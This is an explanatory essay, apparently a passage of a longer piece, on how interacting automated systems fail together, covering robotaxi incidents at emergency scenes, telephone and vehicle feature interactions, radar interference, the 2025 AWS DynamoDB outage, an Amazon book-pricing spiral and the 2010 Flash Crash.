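Passengers can also disrupt a robotaxi by falling asleep and not getting out when the ride ends. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg story from July 2026, describes a man who dozed off on a six-minute ride in Los Angeles. Waymo's remote assistance staff tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911 when that failed. He woke nearly an hour after the ride had ended, when firefighters opened the door.

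Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, the city's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital, which would be about three of the 99. Because those few passengers may need help, a company can't tell its staff to ignore everyone who seems to be asleep, but the other 96 or so calls tied up crews that somebody else might have needed.

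The driverless taxi service was designed on the assumption that passengers would get out when they arrived. Taxi drivers had always shouted at passengers who didn't, or shaken them by the shoulder, and nobody had to list this among the drivers' duties. Such jobs are easy to overlook, like the maintenance and rescue work that Alexander and colleagues described. Another is closing the door, which some passengers leave open when they get out. The companies then pay nearby gig workers to shut it.

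The emergency calls were a problem before 2026. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* reported on a letter in which San Francisco officials described three calls within a couple of months about unresponsive Cruise passengers. Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023, so officials had raised the problem years before Austin counted its 99 calls. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, suggested to Bloomberg that such problems can last because a company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility.

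### When emergency workers overrule the road

A police officer at a junction may wave traffic through a red light, and human drivers know to follow the officer. A driverless car has to detect the officer, recognise that the gesture is meant for it, and determine whether the person making it has the authority to direct traffic. The last step is difficult because the car must follow the officer's gestures to avoid getting stuck at the light, without letting anyone who waves, such as the man in the Cybercab video, control it.

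Cordons create a similar conflict with the car's map, which may show a street as open when firefighters have just closed it with cones. Emergency vehicles can also require other traffic to do something unusual. An opinion article in Streetsblog gives the example of an ambulance that needs a robotaxi to clear an intersection, and argues that regulators should test what the car does when ordinary rules don't cover the situation. In all these situations, the car's usual rules are wrong, and the people who know this are too busy to give it instructions.

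On 8 July, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders over the previous several months. Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise and respond to flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The letter doesn't include the number of incidents or any company names, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is or which company's cars are worst.

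NHTSA called the cars' inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", meaning the system lacks an ability it needs, whether or not any part is broken. It also refused to let developers describe these scenes as "edge cases", the engineers' term for rare or extreme situations. Fires and road accidents happen daily in cities, so a company with hundreds of cars on the road should expect its cars to encounter them often, even though a single car may seldom do so.

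The same month, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. NHTSA's letter promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July but set no deadline for fixes. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* later reported that the problems remained after the end of July, but it mistakenly called that date the deadline.

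Better sensors would solve only part of this problem, because emergency workers also have to deal with the car. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb where Waymo operates, told Bloomberg that each company has its own procedure for immobilising a vehicle, opening its doors and reaching its remote staff. A crew that arrives within four minutes of a call has no time to look up which procedure applies.

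### Why these cases barely appear in crash records

Robotaxis can cause these problems and still crash less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

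Companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, a method they admit is subjective. They also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, because other companies don't publish enough data to calculate a rate.

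The result still looks solid for crashes as a whole, and earlier studies using other methods found similar results. It is less certain for individual cities, deaths and injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, based on two crashes. There were no deaths, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so this is little evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower. Injury crashes were 81% less common, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody in them.

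None of this conflicts with the cases above, because a crash requires an impact. The man who kept Fulop's car in place for six minutes did not cause a crash, and neither did the sleeping passengers. The dozens of Waymos that a blackout stranded in San Francisco in December 2025 would not count as crashes either. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient gets worse, the harm appears in hospital records rather than crash data.

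Even when a bystander's disruption leads to a crash, the statistics may leave out the bystander. Teoh and colleagues counted a pedestrian as involved only if something touched them. If the Jeep had hit the back of the Cybercab, their method would have recorded a rear-end collision between two vehicles and left out the man who caused it. Minor contact is left out too. Of the 39 incidents in their sample that did involve a pedestrian, they judged 33 too slight for an ordinary driver to report.

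Sudden stops would most likely cause rear-end collisions. Griffith mentions a 2023 study that found self-driving cars were twice as likely as human drivers to be in a rear-end collision, a finding Waymo disputed. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the true difference could be close to zero. There is therefore no good evidence yet that self-driving cars are causing many collisions by stopping for people who step out in front of them.

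Measuring crashes per mile also hides disruption. A car that stands in front of a fire station for an hour adds no crashes and no miles, so its crash rate does not change. Waymo's cars stop whenever a person is near, which probably helps keep their crash rate low, but the attacker in San Francisco took advantage of this behavior. A regulator who looked only at crashes would see the benefit of the behavior and miss most of the problems it causes.

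Measuring the disruption would require figures such as how many minutes robotaxis block roads or the number of emergency calls per thousand trips. Robotaxi companies don't publish statistics on sleeping passengers or medical emergencies. San Francisco did not give Bloomberg its numbers despite repeated requests, but Austin officials said the city had 250 incidents involving sleeping passengers in 2025. Human drivers also block ambulances and drive into closed streets, but there is no good count of how often they do, so nobody can say whether robotaxis are worse.

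## How can two systems that each work correctly fail together?

Two automated systems can each do what their designers asked and still produce a result that nobody wanted. Engineers call this failure a feature interaction. Much of the early research dealt with telephone networks, where a feature is a function that a company adds to the basic service.

Suppose a telephone customer has both call waiting, which beeps when someone rings while she is on the phone, and call forwarding, which sends callers to another number when her line is busy. If a second call arrives while she is talking, the network can beep or forward the call, but it can't do both. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) use this example in *Feature interaction*, their review of the field. They explain that companies usually add features one at a time, and that different developers tend to write them and test each one alone.

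Their definition is short. Let A and B be two features, and let P and Q be their requirements. The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", and A ⊕ B means the two features running together. An interaction occurs when

A ⊨ P and B ⊨ Q, but A ⊕ B ⊭ P ∧ Q.

Suppose a phone line has call waiting, which must beep when a second call arrives, and call forwarding, which must forward a second call when the line is busy. Each feature passes its own test, but together they can't satisfy both requirements. Testing them separately will never reveal this conflict, however thorough the tests are.

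Interactions are harder to spot when the features belong to different people. In another of Calder and colleagues' examples, one customer blocks calls from her phone to a particular number. She calls a friend whose line is busy, and his phone forwards her call to the number she blocked. Neither customer's own settings conflict, and the two features may run in different parts of the network.

Some interactions are useful. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, Zave complains that most of the literature treats all interactions as bad, and adds that whether one is good or bad is often subjective.

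Researchers also differ on how far better requirements would solve the problem. *Fundamental Constructs in Programming Languages* (2021) gives the example of a flood prevention system that shuts off a building's water, which the fire sprinklers need. It attributes such interactions to incomplete requirements and suggests that the flood system should check whether turning off the water is safe. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) accepts that weak specifications usually cause the individual failures but argues that the general problem is much bigger. The telephone example supports the second view. More detailed requirements would not let a call wait on one line while it rings on another, so someone has to decide which requirement takes priority. Even the flood system's designers could add the safety check only if they knew that a building might have sprinklers.

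### Two commands for one brake

Features in a car often compete for the same actuator. *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* (Bocovich and Atlee, 2014) describes a car with cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has chosen, and speed-limit control, which slows the car when it exceeds the legal limit. Suppose the driver has chosen 120 kilometres per hour and enters a 100 zone at 110. Cruise control commands more acceleration and speed-limit control commands less. The car can have only one acceleration at a time, so it cannot meet both requirements. If the software executes whichever command arrives last, the result depends on timing, a fault known as a race condition.

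Bocovich and Atlee write that the 2010 Toyota Prius's braking features interacted badly and reduced drivers' ability to brake, which led to several crashes and injuries.

In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for such conflicts in two versions of an industrial self-driving system. The system's four features (cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking) could each command both the brake and the throttle. If a pedestrian stepped out while the car ahead was pulling away, cruise control would command the car to speed up just as pedestrian protection commanded it to stop. At every time step, separate integration software turned the features' commands into one final command for each actuator.

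The system's engineers had already written rules for the conflicts they knew about. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues then ran the software in a simulator with another car, a pedestrian, a traffic sign and varying fog. Their search program steered the tests towards situations in which one feature overrode another and the car came close to breaking a safety requirement. On average it found 5.9 undesired interactions in one version and 7.2 in the other. The engineers confirmed that these were real faults they had not known about. The faults were in an early model of the software, not the final product, so we can't use them to estimate how often cars on the road have such conflicts. But they suggest that engineers can miss several conflicts in a system with only four features.

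### When one radar drowns out another's echo

Two systems can also interfere without sharing any hardware. Many cars use radar to measure the distance to other vehicles. The radar sends out chirps, short radio signals that rise steadily in frequency, and detects their echoes. The longer an echo takes to return, the farther away the object is. Other cars' radars use the same frequencies, and their signals can be far stronger than the echoes.

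Imagine two cars with identical radars approaching each other, a distance R apart. For the first car's radar, the oncoming car is both the object it has to detect and the source of the interference. The other radar's signal makes a one-way trip. As it travels, it spreads over a sphere with area 4πR², so its power falls with the square of the distance:

P_direct = P_t G_t G_r λ² / (4πR)²

Here P_t is the transmitted power, G_t and G_r describe how strongly the transmitting and receiving antennas focus the signal, and λ is the wavelength.

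The echo has to travel out and back. On the way out it weakens in the same way. The oncoming car then reflects some of it, and engineers describe how much with an area σ, the car's radar cross-section. On the way back the reflected signal spreads over a second sphere, so we multiply by σ / 4πR²:

P_echo = P_t G_t G_r λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

The echo therefore falls with the fourth power of distance. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels everything that the two radars have in common:

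P_direct / P_echo = 4πR² / σ

*Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) gives equations for the power of the echo and of the signal received directly from another car's radar, and uses a cross-section of 10 square metres for a vehicle. At 100 metres, the direct signal is stronger than the echo by a factor of 4π × 10,000 / 10, or about 12,600, which is 41 decibels. At 200 metres the ratio is four times as large, or 47 decibels. The echo is therefore weakest relative to the direct signal when the other car is far away, which is when an early warning would help most.

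The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has made similar predictions. CleanTechnica's *AV Radar* (2021) quotes an NHTSA study of traffic on a two-lane highway that predicted interference nearly 40 decibels stronger than a typical echo. For rear-facing radars, which are weaker than the forward radars of the cars behind them, the predicted difference was nearly 50 decibels.

For these figures, I assumed that both radars have the same power and antennas and point straight at each other, with no obstacles or reflections from the road. The more important assumption is that the two signals overlap in time and frequency, because a receiver of this type filters out even strong signals outside a narrow band around its own chirp. The 41 decibels is therefore the difference in power at the antenna when the signals do overlap, not the chance of missing a car.

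The effect of an overlap depends on how fast the other radar's chirps rise in frequency. If they rise at a different rate from the radar's own, they cross the receiver's band briefly and add noise, which shortens the radar's detection range. If they rise at the same rate, the receiver may process them as echoes and register a "ghost", an object that isn't there. A matching chirp that arrives one microsecond after the radar sent its own looks like an object 150 metres ahead, because a radio signal takes one microsecond to travel 150 metres and back.

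Miccoli and colleagues think most current radars probably pick a starting frequency at random and keep it. Makers can also reduce interference in the signal after the radar receives it. *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* (2025) describes one way to do this, which works because an interfering chirp keeps its chirp shape in the receiver's output. According to a project report from Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, interference already affects car radars to some extent, but drivers are unlikely to notice because manufacturers keep improving the radars.

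Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, agree that interference between car radars is "not critical today", but they are concerned about a future in which every car has several. They simulated dense highway traffic under those conditions and found a high risk of malfunctions. NHTSA's *Estimating Impacts of Mutual Interference of Automotive Radars* (2018) had already warned that radars that work well alone may do much worse among many others, which is also a reason to be careful with tests on an empty track.

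Different kinds of radio can interfere too. Some cars exchange safety messages over short-range radio, on channels close to those that Wi-Fi networks can use. NHTSA tested the effect of Wi-Fi on these messages and found potentially disruptive interference at ranges of up to 400 metres, though 100 to 200 was more typical, even with the two systems on separate channels. The interference generally got worse as the channels got closer in frequency. NHTSA didn't imitate the traffic on a real Wi-Fi network, so the measurements show that the interference can occur but not how often drivers would encounter it.

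### When the machines come from different makers

A company that makes both systems can look at both designs. Calder and colleagues noticed that this was becoming harder in telephone networks as more companies sold features. No company knew what all the features did, and none could change a competitor's. The same problem now exists on streets, where a robotaxi may meet a delivery robot whose software the robotaxi's designers have never seen.

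On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video in which the robot crosses the street, reaches the kerb, backs up a little to correct its position and moves towards the ramp before the car hits it. Waymo told TechCrunch that its software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object and braked hard, and that the car was travelling at 4 miles per hour on impact. Nobody was in the car.

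In its report to NHTSA, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), Waymo adds that the car had a green light and the robot was crossing against a steady red hand. According to the report, the robot stopped in the leftmost lane of the street the car was entering. The car began to turn into the rightmost lane, and the robot started moving again. TechCrunch could not confirm from the video that the robot had crossed against a signal. It also wrote that neither machine was damaged, while Waymo reported damage to both.

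One explanation is that each system expected the other to behave differently than it did. Waymo programs its cars to be more cautious around pedestrians. A delivery robot uses crosswalks and kerb ramps as a pedestrian does, but the car classed it as an object. When a delivery robot stops in the road, it may be giving way, stuck, or lining up with a ramp. If a car assumes the robot is giving way, it will go ahead, and the robot may then finish its manoeuvre in front of the car. This explanation is my inference, because Waymo's report describes the movements but not the software's predictions.

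The collision is also an imperfect example of two machines failing together, because a person may have decided to move the robot. Serve said a remote supervisor was controlling it, as was the company's practice at junctions. It was the first collision between a Serve robot and a robotaxi, and both companies said they were in touch about avoiding another.

Making both machines more cautious might not be enough. Two robots that always give way could meet in a corridor and wait for each other indefinitely. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) lists deadlocks between correctly working warehouse robots as a hazard but doesn't document a case.

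### Which system should give way?

The simplest answer is to rank the features in advance. Telephone companies have long done this. Avaya's *Interactions for Call Waiting Termination* (2012), a product manual, lists features that switch off call waiting on a single-line phone while they are active. A fixed ranking is easy to test, and customers can learn it. It also works for some conflicts in cars. If cruise control signals the car to accelerate while pedestrian protection signals it to brake, the car should brake.

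But sometimes which feature should take priority depends on the situation. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues describe a car approaching a traffic light that is about to turn red. The car ahead speeds up to get through, and cruise control accelerates to follow it, while sign recognition issues a command to brake. Braking is right only if the car can stop safely, which depends on its speed, the weather, the road and the distance to the car behind. Always giving the same feature priority will therefore sometimes be wrong.

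Engineers who treat every pair of features separately also have to write many rankings, since 24 features make 276 pairs. Bocovich and Atlee reduced the work by writing one rule for each thing the features control, so that six rules covered the 24 car features in their study. A rule might choose the lowest acceleration that any feature commands, or the average of the steering commands. Averaging makes sense when one feature is correcting a drift to the left and another is correcting an oversteer to the right. But if one feature steered left around an obstacle and another steered right, the average would send the car straight at it.

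Separate rules can also clash, since hard braking affects how well a car steers. In *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2016) extended the method to cover linked controls and to avoid jerky changes from one moment to the next. They tried it on 15 features in a simulator.

A ranking also ignores the lower-ranked feature when two features conflict, even if both matter. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, imagine a drone carrying an organ for transplant. When turbulence drains its battery to 10%, one feature commands it to land immediately for safety, while another commands it to keep flying because the organ will soon be useless. If landing always takes priority, the drone will be safe, but the patient may die.

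Chu and colleagues' software looks for a compromise by relaxing the requirements as little as possible. It might let the drone fly on until the battery reaches 5%, or slow it down to save power and set the limit at 8%. In simulations with four drone features, it resolved conflicts while each feature still met a weaker version of its requirement. But the compromise reduces the safety margin. If the turbulence continues, 5% may not be enough to reach land. An operator may have to limit how far a requirement can be relaxed, and some requirements can't be relaxed at all.

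Negotiation is a more flexible way to reach a compromise. Calder and colleagues describe telephone features that exchanged proposals until they found an outcome acceptable to all of them, sometimes with a separate program as go-between or arbitrator. In Mitel's MediaPath, a commercial product, features posted their planned actions in a shared data space. But most networks gave features no easy way to communicate, and changing the networks was expensive. When designers could find no good resolution, many had the system end the call. Calder and colleagues thought this was often reasonable, because losing one phone call does little harm. A car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour has no equally harmless way to abandon what it is doing.

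Two controllers that can communicate may still have goals that are hard to compare. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a paper on automated control of modern phone networks, lists comparing such goals as an open problem, along with deciding what to do when both controllers are equally critical.

Separation prevents conflicts by giving each system its own place, time or frequency. The ECC, a European committee on radio spectrum, studied fixed radars that sweep a beam across an area where cars may be using radar too. It proposed, among other conditions, that a fixed radar should leave car radars undisturbed for at least 240 of every 250 milliseconds. With one fixed radar, this gives car radars plenty of undisturbed time, but several fixed radars could together fill that time. The ECC examined only one interfering radar and one affected radar at a time, in ideal conditions. NHTSA's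 Wi-Fi measurements show that signals can also leak between separate channels.

Car radars could also avoid interfering with each other by changing frequency at random, which requires no agreement between makers. How well this works depends on the number of channels. Suppose a radar has five others in range, all six choose channels at random, and any overlap spoils a chirp. With k channels, the chance that at least one of the five is on the same channel as the radar is 1 − (1 − 1/k)⁵, which is 41% with ten channels and 10% with fifty.

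Miccoli and colleagues' front radar sends a burst of 2,000 chirps, called a frame, every 25.6 milliseconds. They count a frame as lost if at least 20% of its chirps are spoiled, and three lost frames in a row as a failure. With my invented numbers, the results would be:

| When the radars change channel | 10 channels | 50 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41% chance of losing every frame | 10% chance of losing every frame |
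| After each frame | A failure about every 0.4 seconds | A failure about every 29 seconds |
| After each chirp | Nearly every frame lost | Almost no frames lost |

Changing channels after each chirp spreads the clashes evenly across all the frames. With fifty channels, about 10% of the chirps in each frame are spoiled, which the radar can tolerate. With ten channels, 41% are spoiled, twice what it can tolerate, so every radar fails. Bazzi and colleagues' much more detailed simulation had a similar result. Changing channels after each chirp was the most effective method they tried, but only when the radars had enough bandwidth. The method is also still difficult to build.

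A radar can decide whether it needs to change channel by listening for other radars in the pause between frames or by counting the spoiled chirps in its last frame. Miccoli and colleagues found in simulations that listening worked better when there was plenty of bandwidth and counting worked better when there was little, but all their simulated radars of the same type had identical settings. Bazzi and colleagues point out that earlier studies of radars that listen before transmitting made the same assumption, although radars on real roads will probably have chirps of different lengths and bandwidths. They think makers would need a common standard before such radars could share the airwaves fairly, and they don't expect an agreement for several years.

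## How do automated systems that react to one another bring down a service or a market?

When automated systems react to one another, failures can build up over minutes or weeks. A conflict over a car's brakes, by contrast, lasts a moment, and engineers can often settle it with a rule about which command takes priority. Some of the slower failures start with a race condition, which depends on unlucky timing, but others grow without one because each reaction triggers a larger one.

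### Two updates in the wrong order

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many websites, and many of AWS's own services, depend on its database service, DynamoDB. To connect to DynamoDB, a program must first look it up in DNS, the internet's system for translating names into the numeric addresses of machines. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the DNS record for DynamoDB in northern Virginia became empty, and programs there could no longer connect to the database.

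A service of this size has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so AWS updates them automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that do this. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread incoming requests across the service, and regularly writes a new plan for which ones to use. An Enactor then applies the plan to one DNS address after another. AWS runs three Enactors independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one Enactor stops.

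Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100. The last plan applied was 99, so plan 100 passes the check.
2. Enactor A works unusually slowly, because it has to keep retrying its update on several addresses. Meanwhile, the Planner writes plans 101 to 150.
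3. Enactor B picks up plan 150, which also passes the check, and quickly applies it to every address.
4. Enactor B finishes and starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 150.
5. At about the same time, Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. It doesn't repeat the check it made in step 1.
6. The clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. But plan 100 is now in use, so all the numeric addresses in the record disappear with it.

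Programmers call this kind of fault "time-of-check to time-of-use" because something changes between a program's check and the action that relies on it. If Enactor A had been on time, the clean-up would have deleted only unneeded plans. Without the clean-up, DynamoDB would have had an outdated list of load balancers, which is much better than an empty one.

AWS calls the race condition a "latent defect", and the design was certainly at fault. But each program ran as written, and the check, the retries and the clean-up were all sensible precautions. Using three Enactors was also sensible, but it made the race possible. A single Enactor would have applied the plans one after another.

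Deleting the plan in use also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans, so the automation could not repair the damage. Engineers traced the problem to DNS at 12:38 a.m. and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes, as the copies of the old record saved on their systems expired.

Accounts of the race differ slightly. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a talk by the AWS engineer Craig Howard, describes three Enactors and unusual delays in acquiring a lock, which makes programs take turns. Amazon's written summary mentions only two Enactors, but in both accounts one Enactor installs an old plan that the clean-up then deletes. Younas (2025) modelled a simplified version of the race using Amazon's summary and a few assumptions of his own. Such a model can show that this sequence of events is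 possible, but only AWS has the records of what its programs did that night.

### Why the outage outlasted its cause

DNS was working again by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption went on for almost twelve more hours. Engineers call a failure "metastable" when it continues after its trigger is gone. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) treats the DNS fault as only the trigger and attributes the scale of the outage to deeper weaknesses.

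The first of these was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Manager programs keep a lease on each physical server, a time-limited claim that they renew by checking the server every few minutes. The check relies on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the DNS failure. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

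When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. In what AWS calls "congestive collapse", the work took so long that attempts expired before the managers could finish them, and new attempts joined the queue.

An example with invented numbers shows how a manager can work at full speed and still stop granting leases, though AWS doesn't describe its queue in this much detail. Suppose the manager can process 100 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. If 500 servers need leases, the manager finishes in five minutes. If 5,000 need them, it grants the first 1,000 in time and the other 4,000 requests expire. A new request for each of those servers then joins the back of the queue. If the manager doesn't discard expired requests, it needs 40 minutes to get through the old ones. By then the new ones have expired too, so it never grants another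 lease.

At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

This moved the delay to the next system, the Network Manager, which gives each new virtual server its network settings and now had a large backlog. By 6:21 it was falling behind, so customers could start new servers but could not always connect to them.

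Some of the new servers went into service behind AWS's load balancers before their settings had arrived. A separate program regularly tests the load-balancing system and removes from DNS any machine that fails. Healthy machines now failed one test and passed the next, so the program kept removing them and putting them back. This extra work slowed the tests, and the delays triggered an automatic failover, which is meant to direct traffic away from a group of data centres in trouble. For some customers, the failover removed so much working capacity that the remaining machines could not carry the load.

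Removing machines that fail a health test normally protects customers, because those machines are broken. That morning, however, machines often failed only because their network settings were late. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., and the healthy machines came back into service. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

Other automatic safeguards failed in similar ways. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large datasets, replaces a machine when its credentials expire. EC2 could not supply replacements, so some groups of machines got stuck halfway through the change and customers could not use them. AWS did not finish restoring them until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. The website for support requests moved to another region as planned. It was also designed to bypass an account-information system if that system did not respond, but the system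 returned invalid data, so the bypass was not triggered and customers could not open support cases.

People had to carry out the recovery because the automation had no suitable response left. The Enactors could not apply a new plan, and EC2 had no established procedure for the collapse of its lease managers, so engineers had to work one out while trying not to make things worse. The load balancers' automatic response was removing healthy machines, and someone had to realise that the service would do better without it.

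Feedback between cloud services can cause problems even without an outage. *RetryGuard* (2025) tested a common combination of DynamoDB and Lambda, an AWS service that runs a customer's code on demand. Lambda adds capacity almost instantly, while DynamoDB, in the mode tested, adjusts only after measuring traffic. When requests arrived faster than DynamoDB could accept them, it rejected some, and Lambda added to the load by sending them again. DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to settle. It also added more capacity than it needed, which raised its cost by about 20%.

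### The $23 million book

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched the prices and worked out what was happening.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. One full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

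0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

After *n* rounds, a starting price P has become P × 1.2684ⁿ. Eisen doesn't know where the spiral began, but if bordeebook's price had started at $100, it would have grown like this:

| Rounds | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,080 |
| 20 | $11,600 |
| 30 | $125,000 |
| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 52 | $23.4 million |

At one round a day, the price would have doubled about every three days and passed $23 million in a little over seven weeks. For the first week or two, the book would only have looked expensive. The rule also fits the prices that Eisen recorded. He saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57 early on, and eight more rounds bring it almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93.

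Each seller's rule probably made sense on its own. Profnath seems to have wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's and send it on if a customer ordered one. Bordeebook had far more customer ratings, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted seller. To make a profit, it had to keep its price well above profnath's.

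Neither rule included a maximum price or any other check that the result was reasonable. On 19 April, a day after the peak, profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. The episode did little harm because nobody had to buy the book.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Dow Jones index was at one point down nearly 1,000 points on the day, according to CNN Money (2010). *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account of the investigation by staff at the two federal regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces most of its summary.

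Investors were already nervous that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. Much of the trouble took place in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $55,000. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale of this size before, it had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

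To avoid disturbing a market, sellers commonly use a volume target, which ties how fast they sell to how much is being traded. Heavy trading should mean there are plenty of buyers, so a seller can sell faster without pushing the price down. This method fails when a rise in volume doesn't come from new buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought many of the first contracts. Together they usually hold no more than three or four thousand, so after building up about 3,300 they began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, with net sales of about 2,000. Because trading volume had risen, the fund's program sold faster. By 2:45, high-frequency traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 and ended with only about 200 more than they had started with.

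A simplified model shows when a loop like this would run away. Let V be the volume in one minute and B the trading that would have happened without the program. Let *h* be the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, including the sale itself. The volume in the next minute is then

B + 0.09 × *h* × V.

If nobody resells the contracts, *h* is 1 and the volume settles at about 1.1 times B. If each contract changes hands five times, the volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If each changes hands twelve times, 0.09 × *h* is greater than 1, and the volume rises every minute until something else stops it. The investigators do not give a value for *h*, so 0.09 × *h* may have stayed below 1. Even then, resales would have led the program to sell much faster than the number of real buyers justified.

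The E-Mini's price fell by about 3% in four minutes and by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. During the pause traders could still enter and cancel orders, and buyers began to return. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon started to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Meanwhile, a second crisis had begun in the shares of individual companies. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data and decide whether to go on. The rule was prudent for any one firm, but many systems paused at about the same time while sell orders kept arriving, including automatic ones that investors had set up in case a price fell. The firms' pauses mostly took away buyers, whereas the exchange's pause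 had stopped buying and selling together.

Some firms then offered to trade less, and others left the market. When sell orders had no ordinary buyers, they were filled at "stub quotes", absurdly high or low prices that firms post only because they must quote some price. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier values, and the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, FINRA, later cancelled them.

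### What caused the crash?

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported soon afterwards that not everybody in the business was convinced by the official explanation that one fund's sale had done so much damage. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange operator CME Group before the final report came out, said the fund's 75,000 E-Minis were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. He argued that CME's markets had "functioned properly".

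But much of that volume came from traders buying and quickly reselling. The CFTC and SEC staff also counted trades by "fundamental" traders, roughly those who intended to keep their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts on balance, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without those sales, fundamental buying would have slightly exceeded fundamental selling on these figures. We can't be sure, because other traders would have acted differently if the fund hadn't sold, but the sale was clearly large enough to matter.

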